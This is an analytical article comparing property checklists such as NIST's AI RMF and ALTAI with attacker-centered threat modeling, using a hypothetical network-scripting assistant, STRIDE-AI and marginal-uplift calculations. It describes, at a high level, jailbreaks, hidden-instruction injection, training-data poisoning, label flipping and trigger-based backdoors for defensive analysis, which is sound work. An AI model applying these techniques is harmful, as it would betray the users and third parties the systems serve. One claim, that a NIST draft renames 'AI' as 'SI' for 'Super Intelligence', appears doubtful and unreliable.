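# Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling as a Complement to Property-Based AI Assessment

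## Listing a system's properties and modeling its attackers

Property-based assessment and threat modeling are two methods for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fit to release. Property-based assessment judges a system against a list of qualities it should have, such as reliability, security, privacy and fairness. Threat modeling, which comes from computer security, produces a structured account of the harm an attacker could do, the steps they would take, and what would stop them. Most official guidance on "trustworthy AI" is written as a list of properties, while threat models have mainly been used by security engineers.

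General-purpose models brought the two methods together. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) recalls that developers used to build one model per problem, such as one to decide on loans and another to spot cancerous cells. Judging the model therefore also meant judging its use. This is no longer true of a foundation model, which a developer trains once and customers then put to many uses. Even if the model is accurate, private and fair, one of its customers may be an attacker, meaning a person or group who deliberately causes harm. Whether releasing the model was wise then also depends on what the attacker wants, what the attacker could already do, and how much the model adds.

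### Property-based assessment

The American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, deploy or use AI systems. It describes a trustworthy system by seven characteristics, some of them pairs. The system should be valid and reliable, which is the base on which the rest stands. It should also be safe, be secure and resilient, be accountable and transparent, and be explainable and interpretable. Lastly, it should protect privacy and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. (A notice on the web version of the list, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), announces a revision.)

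NIST's definitions of "safe" and "secure and resilient" matter most for misuse. NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international standard, which says that a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", bring about a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains its "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" through mechanisms that "prevent unauthorized access and use". Common security concerns are inputs crafted to fool the model, poisoned training data, and theft of the model or its data. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, and NIST extends resilience to cover "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data".

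An organization that follows the framework assigns responsibilities (Govern), establishes the context of use and makes an initial decision on whether to proceed (Map), tests the system, largely one characteristic at a time (Measure), and ranks the risks and acts on them (Manage). NIST sets no pass mark, so each organization decides how much risk to accept and how to handle trade-offs between characteristics, as when privacy techniques reduce accuracy. Senior and Taylor, in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, are building risk-assessment software that follows the framework, and they see in it a large focus on the "compromise" of trustworthiness characteristics. Their software also treats harm as the loss of a desirable characteristic. In one of its threat patterns, the training data lose their integrity, which makes the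 training algorithm unreliable.

Europe's counterpart is a questionnaire. The European Commission convened a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and politics. The group published ethics guidelines in 2019, tried out a checklist on more than 350 stakeholders, and presented the final version in July 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) has seven headings, which the group calls requirements:

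- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- environmental and societal well-being
- accountability

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions under these headings, which developers answer about their own system. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reviewed the online version, which turns the answers into a spider diagram with one axis per requirement and a list of suggested improvements. Users cannot see how much weight each answer carries. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports results from the tool, with the highest score for privacy and data governance and lower scores for human oversight and societal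 well-being. The tool offered no recommendations for those two weaker headings.

Radclyffe and colleagues like that the checklist turns high-level principles into procedures. Their strongest criticism is that it doesn't account for how dangerous a system is to begin with. The checklist applies the same questions and the same scale to software that allocates seats on an airplane and software that flies the airplane.

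### Threat modeling and its three starting points

Adam Shostack, who ran the threat-modeling part of Microsoft's secure-development program, boiled the practice down to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them as follows:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

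The wording took from 2006 to 2014 to settle. "Working on", rather than "building", keeps a team's attention on the part of the product that it can still change easily. "What can go wrong?" lets people without security training answer, and avoids arguments about what counts as a threat. The third question leaves room for fixing a problem, accepting the risk, passing it to someone else or dropping a feature. The fourth covers whether the work was effective and efficient. A group of practitioners later softened it to "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* Shostack has mixed feelings about that change because it's hard to say what good enough would be.

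None of the four questions mentions an attacker. The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modeling in terms of properties, as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A team can do respectable threat modeling without describing who might attack, so an attacker-centered threat model is one choice among several. In his 2008 magazine column *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack explained the choice using the example of a house. The owner can start from assets, such as jewelry and photographs, and consider how someone might get at them. The owner can also start from the building, with its fences, picture window and a tree that anyone can climb, or from the burglars.

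For software, the assets are things like a database of credit-card numbers, and the building is the program's design. In the system-focused approach in Microsoft's training page *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*, the team reviews each process, data store, data flow, outside party and trust boundary (a line where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part). Starting from burglars requires an attacker profile, which describes the attacker's goal, skill, knowledge, money, equipment, organization and time. The goal defines what counts as success, and the other traits determine which steps the attacker can manage alone and where the attempt is likely to stall.

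Shostack was unenthusiastic about starting from attackers. He wrote that it works "great" against a foreign army with a known doctrine and weapons that take years to build, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. Some people design better when they think like an attacker, but he doubted that anyone could teach this as a reproducible process, and he advised those who insisted on it to write down a small standard set of attackers. His 2014 textbook, in the chapter that appears as O'Reilly's *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, states that "a focus on software is usually the most appropriate strategy." The security consultant Gunnar Peterson disagreed in a review that Shostack + Friends (2014) reprinted in part. He thought that the software-first view suits software companies, but that banks and health-care firms get further by starting from accounts and confidential data, because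 more of the organization can take part and the link to business losses is clearer. Microsoft's current advice for AI also favors assets. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* has a section headed "Start with assets, not attacks" and counts users' safety and trust among the assets.

All of this advice is for people who want to defend a system they are building. Shostack's preference for diagrams suits them, because an attack has to enter the system somewhere and a diagram shows where. The preference makes less sense when the attacker does not want to break the system.

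### Attacks on the system and attacks with it

An attack on an AI system targets the system, its data or its users, for example by poisoning the training data, stealing the model, or hiding instructions in a web page for the model to obey when it reads the page. An attack with the system uses it as a tool against a third party. The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI, of December 2018, already distinguished the two. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies catastrophic risks, advised the expert group by quoting the plan's statement that governments need to understand how to protect AI technologies from attacks and, separately, "how to address any potential abuse of AI for malicious purposes".

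The distinction is easy to lose because neither of the two established professional vocabularies, safety and security, matches it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes how safety work has traditionally aimed to prevent harm, mostly accidental, that a system inflicts on the world around it, while security work has aimed to protect the system itself from adversaries. In an attack with the system, the harm falls on the outside world, as in safety, but someone intends it, as in security, so each profession can reasonably suppose that the problem belongs to the other. Funding has followed the same split. Qi and colleagues point out that the US National Science Foundation's program on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

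*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses an example from cryptography to clarify the boundary between safety and security. Alice sends Bob a message. It is a safety problem if noise on the line garbles the message, and a security problem if an eavesdropper, Eve, alters it. The example is clear but omits the case in which Alice and Bob use a working line, free of interference, to plan a burglary.

Microsoft comes closer to covering attacks that use the system as a tool. It asks three questions about the adversary: who it is, what it is trying to achieve, and "How could the system help them (intentionally or not)?" The third question could cover such attacks, but in each of Microsoft's examples the attacker turns the system against its owner or users, by extracting sensitive data, coercing agents into misusing their tools, triggering high-impact actions through indirect inputs, or manipulating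 outputs to mislead the people who rely on them.

Assessing an attack carried out with the system requires measuring how much the system helps the attacker. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why. Researchers had found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it has learned to refuse, and often demonstrated them by making a model explain how to build a bomb. Critics replied that the explanations were naive and impractical, so nobody was any less safe. Qi and colleagues answer that refusal was a property the system was supposed to have, that the attack broke it, and that this failure is worth studying as such because later models will know more. Both sides seem right, because they are answering different questions. Qi and colleagues are asking whether the system's safeguard held, while the critics are asking whether the answer brought a person closer to building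 a bomb, which depends on what that person could have found out anyway.

Marginal uplift puts the second question in numbers. For a stated attacker and a stated goal,

**marginal uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success at baseline)**

where P is a probability and the baseline is what the attacker could do without the model in question, using search engines, textbooks, hired help or other models. Changes in speed and cost fit in too, if the goal includes a deadline and a budget: a model that halves the time an attack takes will raise the chance of finishing within a month. The result can be negative, since a model that gives confident bad advice may leave an attacker worse off than a library would. And uplift falls short of being a measure of risk. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and uplift supplies only a change in the probability,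 for one kind of attacker at a time.

### One coding assistant, assessed twice

A hypothetical coding assistant, sold to companies by subscription, writes and runs scripts for managing computer networks. An administrator might ask it to list every machine on the company's network, find those that lack a security update, and run a command on all of them. An attacker with a foothold in that network would want to do the same things, and the assistant would help either of them equally well.

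An assessor goes through the seven characteristics, thinking of the customers whom the company has in mind.

| Characteristic | What the assessor finds | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Scripts do what the user asked, at a steady and high rate | Yes |
| Safe | No danger to people or property in ordinary office use | Yes |
| Secure and resilient | Hidden instructions in files don't hijack it; outsiders can't reach the model or customers' code | Yes |
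| Accountable and transparent | The company documents each version and names the staff who answer for it | Yes |
| Explainable and interpretable | Every script comes with a correct account of what it does and why | Yes |
| Privacy-enhanced | The company deletes customers' code after each session | Yes |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It works equally well across languages and types of user | Yes |

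The burglar benefits from nearly every property in the table. Reliability gives the burglar scripts that work, explanations teach a beginner what to try next, and deleting the code removes evidence. Security helps slightly by keeping others from tampering with the burglar's session. The burglar's access is also authorized, because the burglar pays for a subscription. The harm occurs on the network of a firm that has never heard of the assistant, and the table doesn't mention that firm.

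The same product can also be assessed by modeling an attacker. Suppose a lone beginner wants to lock the files of a small accounting firm and demand payment, within a month and on a few hundred dollars. The beginner can follow a tutorial but can't adapt it when the firm's network differs from the one in the tutorial, and most such attempts stall there. With free tools and online forums, the chance of success is, say, 2%. The assistant adapts scripts very well, so using it raises the chance to 12%, a marginal uplift of 10 percentage points.

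Suppose also a practiced crew of five who go after hospital chains. They succeed 60% of the time without the assistant and 64% with it, because it saves them some tedious work. Their uplift is only 4 points. But if the beginner's success costs a victim $50,000 and the crew's costs $5 million, the assistant adds an expected $5,000 of damage per attempt by the beginner and $200,000 per attempt by the crew. The attacker who gains least in probability can matter most, and a single figure for "the" uplift of a model would hide this. (All these numbers are made up. Getting real ones is hard, and the whole calculation is worth little if the profile or the baseline is wrong.)

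Uplift also depends on things outside the product. If another company published a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the beginner's baseline might rise from 2% to 11%. The uplift from the original assistant would then fall to 1 point, even though the assistant and every row of the table stayed the same. Uplift can't be added to the list as an eighth characteristic because it describes a relation between a model, an attacker and the state of the world on a given date.

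Whether threat modelers see any of this depends on where they start. A team that starts from the software draws the assistant's components, looks for places where someone could break in, and will find hijacking and stolen passwords. A team that starts from assets will list the model, customers' code and the company's name, but it will consider the accounting firm only if somebody thinks of other people's networks as an asset to protect. A team that starts from the burglar will consider the firm immediately. Shostack's objection still applies, because two teams may imagine quite different burglars, and his remedy of a short written set of attackers seems right.

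The profile also helps answer his third question, what to do. The company could make customers prove that they control a network before the assistant will scan it. That might cut the beginner's chance from 12% to 4%. The crew would probably buy or steal a verified account and keep most of their 4 points, so the company would need another safeguard for them, perhaps monitoring for patterns of use that no administrator shows. To judge whether it did a good job, the company would estimate the uplift again with the safeguards on and count what honest administrators lost.

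### What property lists ask about misuse

Property lists can cover misuse, and an assessor who read NIST's text broadly would have hesitated over at least two rows of that table. Safety holds "under defined conditions", and an assessor could define those conditions to include a dishonest customer, in which case the assistant plainly endangers property. Resilience explicitly covers "abuse or misuse".

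The Map function goes further. NIST hopes organizations will use it for "anticipating risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use". Under Map 1.1, they should document "the specific set or types of users along with their expectations", and the good and bad effects of the system's uses on individuals, communities, organizations, society and the planet. Under Map 5.1, they should document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. A conscientious team could include criminals among the types of users and assess the effects of their use in the same way.

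ALTAI also leaves room for modeling attackers. The sample questions that Radclyffe and colleagues quote include whether the developers had testers attack the system, whether they defined risks and risk levels "in each specific use-case", and whether the system could have a "negative impact on society at large or democracy". According to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, the robustness questions require designers to justify their choice of safeguards on several grounds, including misuse. In *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, the robustness requirement calls for "adversarial/misuse-case analysis", with reports from test attacks as evidence. The expert group's 2019 pilot list had asked developers directly to what degree their system could be dual-use (useful for harmful as well as peaceful ends) and whether they had taken precautions such as withholding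 the research.

The lists include misuse, but items such as Map 5.1, which covers its likelihood, are hard to answer for the coding assistant. If the product has a million customers, the chance that at least one of them is a criminal is close to 100%, but that figure doesn't help the team make a decision. To get one that could, the team has to specify the criminal, what they are attempting and how skilled they are. NIST's item doesn't require such an attacker profile. The framework's appendix describes the people around an AI system at length, from designers and procurement staff to end users and affected communities, but has no entry for those who mean harm.

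Neither list calls for the attacker's baseline, meaning what the attacker could do without the AI system. NIST does discuss a "human baseline", but there the term means the performance of the people whose work an AI system will support or take over, so that an organization can tell whether the system does the job better. Assessing misuse requires comparing a burglar who has the assistant with the same burglar without it. ALTAI's test attacks don't make that comparison either, so they can show that the assistant will write the script but not that the script was what the burglar lacked.

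Past uses and incident reports, which Map 5.1 relies on as evidence, are also a weaker guide to attacks than to accidents. They give a fair idea of how often a system fails by itself. But Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it, and that attackers change their methods. They therefore prefer to reason from the worst case. Microsoft distrusts multiplying likelihood by impact for a different reason: one-in-a-million behavior may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It advises teams to set priorities by severity alone and consider likelihood only when deciding how to respond. This keeps teams from dismissing a severe harm because it seems unlikely, but it would also give the same priority to an assistant that raises a burglar's chance of success by ten percentage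 points and one that doesn't raise it at all, provided the burglary was equally severe.

Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM get closer to modeling attackers, from the governance side. They want a model's use to determine which risks matter, and they include "who is using it" in the context an organization should examine. For instance, the risk of misuse carries more weight if outsiders can write part of the prompt. This works well as long as the organization that deploys a model knows how it is used, but an attacker who has to state a use will claim a legitimate one, such as an administrator's.

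My reading of these texts would be unfair if it suggested that NIST or the expert group had ruled the attacker out.

An organization can add a profile and a baseline to Map and still follow the framework. But a team that answers only the printed questions can record "misuse" without learning whether the assistant makes burglary any easier.

### What an attacker model leaves out

Much of what goes wrong with AI systems involves no attacker. NIST sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and notes that each can occur "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". If the coding assistant wrote worse code for people who describe their problem in Portuguese, the cause might be thin training data, and even a detailed profile of an attacker wouldn't lead anyone to check for that. Such a profile would also miss plain errors. If an administrator asks for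 a script to tidy up old backups and the script deletes the current ones, the loss may exceed anything the beginner could have caused. Opacity is even harder to fit into an attacker-centered model because it often does no visible damage. Someone who is refused a loan by a system and can't find out why has a grievance, even though no adversary was involved.

Microsoft concedes that traditional threat models often miss such harms, including overreliance on wrong outputs, reinforcement of bias and erosion of trust. It proposes widening threat modeling to include "accidental misuse", as when users credit a system with more intelligence than it has. Shostack's second question is broad enough to cover this. But a threat model this broad needs the property list again, because somebody has to know that fairness and accuracy can fail.

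Evidence about safeguards can mislead in the same way if it comes from only one method. Developers train models on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks easily get around this training. Qi and colleagues warn against concluding that the training is worthless. It reduces accidental harm, such as a toxic reply to an innocent question, even though it fails against a determined attacker. An assessor who considered only attackers would discard a measure that protects most users in ordinary use.

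An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine proposes using the two methods at different stages. It uses catalogs of known attacks on AI systems for the second of the four questions, what can go wrong, and the NIST framework for the fourth, whether the team did a good enough job, because privacy, safety, fairness and explainability also need checking. The article covers attacks on the system, but the same order also suits attacks that use it. In the coding example, the company decided to make customers prove that they control a network. Large firms can do this in minutes, but a student practicing on borrowed equipment or a volunteer who looks after a village school's computers may not be able to do it at all. The company chose this safeguard by modeling attackers, but it needs the fairness row of the property list to notice whom the safeguard excludes.

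## Threat models built from a list of properties

The oldest way to combine the two methods is to derive the threats from the properties. A team lists the properties its system should have and treats the loss of each one as a threat. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg defined at Microsoft, does this for security. The name is an acronym for six threats, each of which breaks one property.

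Engineers go through the six letters for each part of a system, which gives them a concrete way to answer Shostack's question about what can go wrong. They don't need experience attacking systems or a view on who might attack theirs. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* keeps the six pairs and redefines the properties for machine learning.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example in ordinary software | What the property means for a model in STRIDE-AI |
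|---|---|---|---|
| **S**poofing | Authenticity | An attacker logs in as the administrator | The output verifiably came from the model |
| **T**ampering | Integrity | An attacker changes a record | Unauthorized outsiders can't change or add to the information that the model uses or generates |
| **R**epudiation | Non-repudiation | An attacker deletes the log entry for a login | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
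| **I**nformation disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief sells data on users' behavior to a competitor | Using the model exposes only its input and output |
| **D**enial of service | Availability | An attacker uses up a network's capacity | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| **E**levation of privilege | Authorization | A user gives their own account an administrator's rights | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive outputs |

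The new definition of availability differs from ordinary usage. A model that answers every query instantly, but with noise, counts as unavailable. An attacker can cause this by ruining the training data, without touching the servers.

The test for confidentiality is more exact. It compares a model *F*, trained on a set of labeled examples, with a model *F′*, trained on the same set but with one example *e* replaced by a random one. *F* is confidential if someone who watches it at work can infer no more about *e* than someone who watches *F′*. Some models fail this test by design. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar training example, so it has to store its training data, and a company that deploys the classifier on an outside service hands over the data too.

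### Training data taken through STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani tried their method on a European renewable-energy company. Sensors at its power stations send readings to a logger card, which signs them. The company's platform labels the readings and streams them to a separate machine-learning platform, TOREADOR, where a model learns to predict equipment failures.

The method has five steps. A security expert first states the objectives, which are the six properties. The expert then surveys the system's assets and connections, and in the third step selects the assets that matter for security. Here there are nine, including the model's parameters, its predictions and the stream of training data.

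In the fourth step the expert looks up the threats. The training stream is labeled data, for which STRIDE-AI prescribes authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. In the fifth step the expert works out with the system's developers how each threat could come about. For spoofing, an attacker would pose as the TOREADOR model to the company, or as the company to the model. For tampering, an attacker would inject false data or flip the labels on genuine data.

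Tracing the two tampering routes through the system gives the most useful result. The logger cards sign every reading, so the expert can rule out the injection of false readings. The signature doesn't protect against flipped labels, because the company adds the labels after the card has signed. This shows an engineer which gap to close, although the paper doesn't cover the choice of safeguards.

The lookup table also shows why it is important to assign the right properties to each asset. It doesn't list availability for labeled data, but its known attacks on labeled data include one that targets availability, in which an attacker adds so many random examples that no model trained on the set can produce a meaningful answer. An expert would probably still catch this attack under tampering, since unauthorized additions violate integrity. Where two properties overlap less, such an omission could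 hide a threat completely.

### How much of a trustworthiness list STRIDE reaches

All six properties concern security, while lists for trustworthy AI also include qualities such as fairness and transparency. Lee, Cho and colleagues, in *Beyond STRIDE*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, measured the gap. They set out four research questions:

1. Are traditional threat-modeling methods sufficient for AI-based services?
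2. What framework, covering several attributes, should designers use?
3. What additional requirements does that framework identify?
4. Do the requirements match regulation, and do different people interpret them consistently?

The researchers drew eight attributes from two standards on AI concepts and seven AI-specific standards and directives: security, safety, reliability, transparency, accountability, fairness, human-centricity and privacy. They then collected 21 methods of analysis from two standards and two surveys, and kept eight after using 38 papers to check that the methods work in practice. This check puts recent methods at a disadvantage. It excluded MAESTRO, a 2025 framework for AI agents (systems in which a model takes actions, such as running commands), because too few peer-reviewed case studies existed.

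Lee and colleagues found that none of 40 earlier studies covered more than two of the eight attributes, and they name STRIDE-AI as the one with the widest coverage. They also used STRIDE alone to derive 27 design requirements, which covered 24% of the technical obligations in the EU's AI Act and none of those on transparency or human oversight. The eight methods together produced 103 requirements, which covered 98 of 100 obligations.

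The 24% is informative, and the zero for transparency makes sense, since a loan system that can't explain its refusals may still have all six STRIDE properties intact. The 98% is less informative because the AI Act is one of the frameworks that name all eight attributes, so a method designed to cover those attributes should match it. The comparison counts obligations covered, so it doesn't show whether the extra 76 requirements would prevent more harm than the first 27. Outside evaluators also assessed three deployed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and their ratings were 92.2% consistent. This is decent evidence that people interpret the framework in the same way, and differing interpretations are a real problem with checklists.

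One of the eight methods in the poster is STPA, a technique from safety engineering that starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. The poster reports that STPA identified hazards in which an AI agent causes harm through actions it is fully authorized to take. STRIDE missed these hazards because no property fails when an agent stays within its permissions.

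### Goals, capabilities and knowledge in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's catalog of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers the attacker in more detail. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goals are violations of properties. An attacker targeting a predictive system, such as a spam filter, may want to disrupt other people's access (an availability breakdown), make the system give the attacker's preferred answers (an integrity violation), or extract restricted information about the model or its data (a privacy compromise). A fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies to generative systems, which produce text or images.

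Capabilities describe what the attacker can control. For generative systems the taxonomy has four:

- **training data control**, the ability to insert or change some of the examples a model learns from
- **query access**, the ability to send the model inputs
- **resource control**, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read
- **model control**, the ability to change the model's parameters, for instance because the developer has published them

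Some of these are cheaper than they sound. For example, if a publisher distributes a training set as a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content.

An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from complete, in a white-box attack, to little or none, in a black-box attack, where the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Defenders study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

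A backdoor attack shows how the categories combine. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to some training images, then shows the finished model an image with the same pattern, which the model misclassifies. The goal is an integrity violation. The attacker needs control of data both during training and after deployment, so a company can stop the attack by denying either kind of control.

All of this still describes the attacker in terms of the system. An extortionist and a business rival who both shut down a service have the same goal in the taxonomy, although only the extortionist will stop when the company pays. "Capabilities" leaves out money, skill, staff and time, which determine whether a person can acquire training data control. This is reasonable for a document meant to give engineers a common language and match attacks to defenses. The taxonomy explicitly does not recommend how much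 risk to accept, so its users must decide.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, and indexes these attacks separately. The 2025 edition covered the security of agents in less than a page, and the revisions NIST presented as of interest to developers were a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks. The draft keeps the scheme of goals, capabilities and knowledge, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and moves the document to a new publication series. Comments are open until December 18.

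### Starting from assets

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue that defenders of AI systems should start from assets. They mainly criticize frameworks that start from attacks, such as MITRE's ATLAS, a catalog of the steps and techniques that attackers use. A defender using such a catalog picks an attack and asks how someone could carry it out against the product, then has to analyze the product again for each new attack.

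They see three further difficulties. Different organizations often run the parts of an AI system on separate infrastructure. A small flaw in one place may become serious only when combined with a flaw elsewhere. Most developers build on models and datasets they can't inspect.

The proposed alternative keeps the description of the product separate from the list of attacks. The defender goes through the product once and records what an adversary could do to each asset, such as read it, change it or add to it. For each component from outside, the defender records an assumption and justifies it, for example by citing the supplier's reputation or records of where the data came from. The defender also keeps a library of attacks that lists the minimum capabilities each one needs. An attack is in scope if the capabilities recorded for the product satisfy every item on the attack's list. When researchers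 discover a new attack, the defender adds it to the library and compares its requirements with the existing record.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor in an image classifier that screens out extremist advertisements. The adversary has to add examples with a hidden pattern to the training data, and later submit a banned advertisement that carries the pattern. Listing the minimum capability needed for the first step reveals an easier route than breaking into the company's storage. If the company collects images from outside for retraining, the adversary only has to contribute some.

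The approach answers Shostack's doubt that anyone can teach people to think like an attacker in a reproducible way, because two teams that examine the same product should find much the same datasets and models. Assets also change more slowly than attackers' techniques.

Defenders following the procedure do still consider different types of adversary, however, such as insiders and remote attackers, because their access differs. In the advertising example, the attack fails if the adversary "cannot afford" to buy the advertising space. A defender would not discover the adversary's budget by studying the training data.

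Money matters for the defender too. The comparison with the library gives a yes or a no for each attack, so a company with forty attacks in scope and a budget for five safeguards still has to choose. Mauri and Damiani needed something extra at the same point, and used a scorecard called DREAD. It rates a threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and takes the average:

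- spoofing: (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0
- tampering: (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4

Spoofing and tampering both count as medium risk. If another expert had rated the exploitability of spoofing at 7 instead of 4, spoofing would have scored 4.6 and ranked above tampering. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and can give inconsistent results, and they use DREAD only for a quick preliminary assessment.

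The energy company couldn't decide what to spend from a score of 4.4, even a consistent one. Suppose, using invented figures, that flipped labels would cause $500,000 of damage through missed equipment failures, and that signing the labels as well as the readings costs $20,000 a year. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 4 percentage points. Whether the chance is that high to begin with depends on who would attempt the attack. An employee with access to the labeling platform might manage it in an afternoon but have no reason to. A group that wants to cause power cuts may know a more direct way than corrupting a maintenance model and waiting for equipment to fail.

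A defender of the asset-based approach can reply that it was meant to avoid such guesses, and that a company may be wrong about who its enemies are. That is a good argument for searching for threats without an attacker in mind, but it doesn't help much with the budget. A company that declines to estimate likelihood still ranks the threats when it pays for one safeguard and not another. The exception is cheap safeguards that block many attacks at once, which are worth buying under almost any estimate.

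### Attacks in which nothing breaks

The approach has a more basic limit, which better estimates can't remove, because an attacker can do harm without violating any property on the list. When the beginner in the coding-assistant example locks an accounting firm's files, all six properties in the STRIDE table still hold, because the assistant is working as intended for a paying customer.

An asset-based analysis also finds no vulnerability, because the accounting firm's files aren't among the assets it covers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define AI-based vulnerabilities as ways for an adversary to manipulate an AI to compromise the product or its users' data, or to steal the AI or its training data.

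Microsoft ran into the problem early. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) try to match each of eleven kinds of attack on machine learning to a traditional security threat. They liken tricking a classifier to elevation of privilege, for example, but name no traditional threat for "neural net reprogramming", in which someone turns a system to a purpose its creator never intended. Their example is outsiders building a deepfake generator on a facial-recognition service. They call this "an abuse scenario", for which a company would sooner disable the offender's account than open a security incident, but they still rate its severity as important to critical. A property did fail in their example, because weak access controls let the outsiders in. Elsewhere in the document, the culprit is an "unscrupulous partner", who may have had legitimate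 access all along.

NIST's fourth goal, misuse enablement, only partly fills the missing row. According to Cisco, the category was already in the taxonomy before the 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues define it as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a system. A jailbreak qualifies, but the beginner's request for a network script doesn't, because the beginner doesn't have to circumvent any restriction to get an answer. If a developer removed every restriction from a model, misuse would become easier, but none of it would count as misuse enablement in the assessment, because there would be no restrictions to circumvent.

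The taxonomy's narrow definition is practical because the same tricks tend to work against different models and for different kinds of misuse, so researchers can classify the tricks without specifying their purpose. This suits someone repairing a filter, but someone deciding whether the filter is worth having needs to know what the tricks would be used for.

Another possible fix is to widen the property of authorization to cover purposes as well as people. The table would then have a row for the beginner's attack, because extortion is not an authorized purpose. But an access control can check an account or a payment, not a purpose, and the row would be the same no matter how much the assistant had helped.

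## The marginal-risk framework for open-weight models

A company that sells access to a model can close an attacker's account, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, run it on a machine that the developer can't see, and pass it on. The developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies. This also weakens property-based assessment, because an assessor can only check the model as released, and attackers can change it afterward.

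*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open-weight models with threat modeling borrowed from computer security. It defined marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that society bears because open models exist, compared with closed models, web search and whatever else attackers already have. Governments needed an assessment of this risk at the time. An executive order had told the US Department of Commerce to report to the president on open models, and the EU had just negotiated an AI Act that partly exempts them. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but they set out their reasoning in enough detail for a skeptic to check it.

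### The six steps

1. Threat identification. The analyst names one kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad. Finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. Existing risk. The analyst estimates how much of this harm already happens without open models.
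3. Existing defenses. These can be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defenses, the analyst looks for what open models add. They add little if they repeat what is on Wikipedia, or if email filters catch machine-written scams as easily as human ones. They add a lot if they make a new harm possible or produce more illegal material than the police can investigate.
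5. Ease of defense. Defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models, so the analyst considers how well they could do so.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues cite Shostack's textbook, but they want to protect society as a whole rather than a single product. Most of the defenses therefore belong to email providers, social media platforms and police forces that may never have dealt with the developer. From the first step, their framework includes the accounting firm that an asset-based analysis overlooked.

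Marginal risk is also wider than marginal uplift, because harm depends on how many people try as well as on how often they succeed. Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but for one type of attacker the idea comes to this:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

**marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm at baseline**

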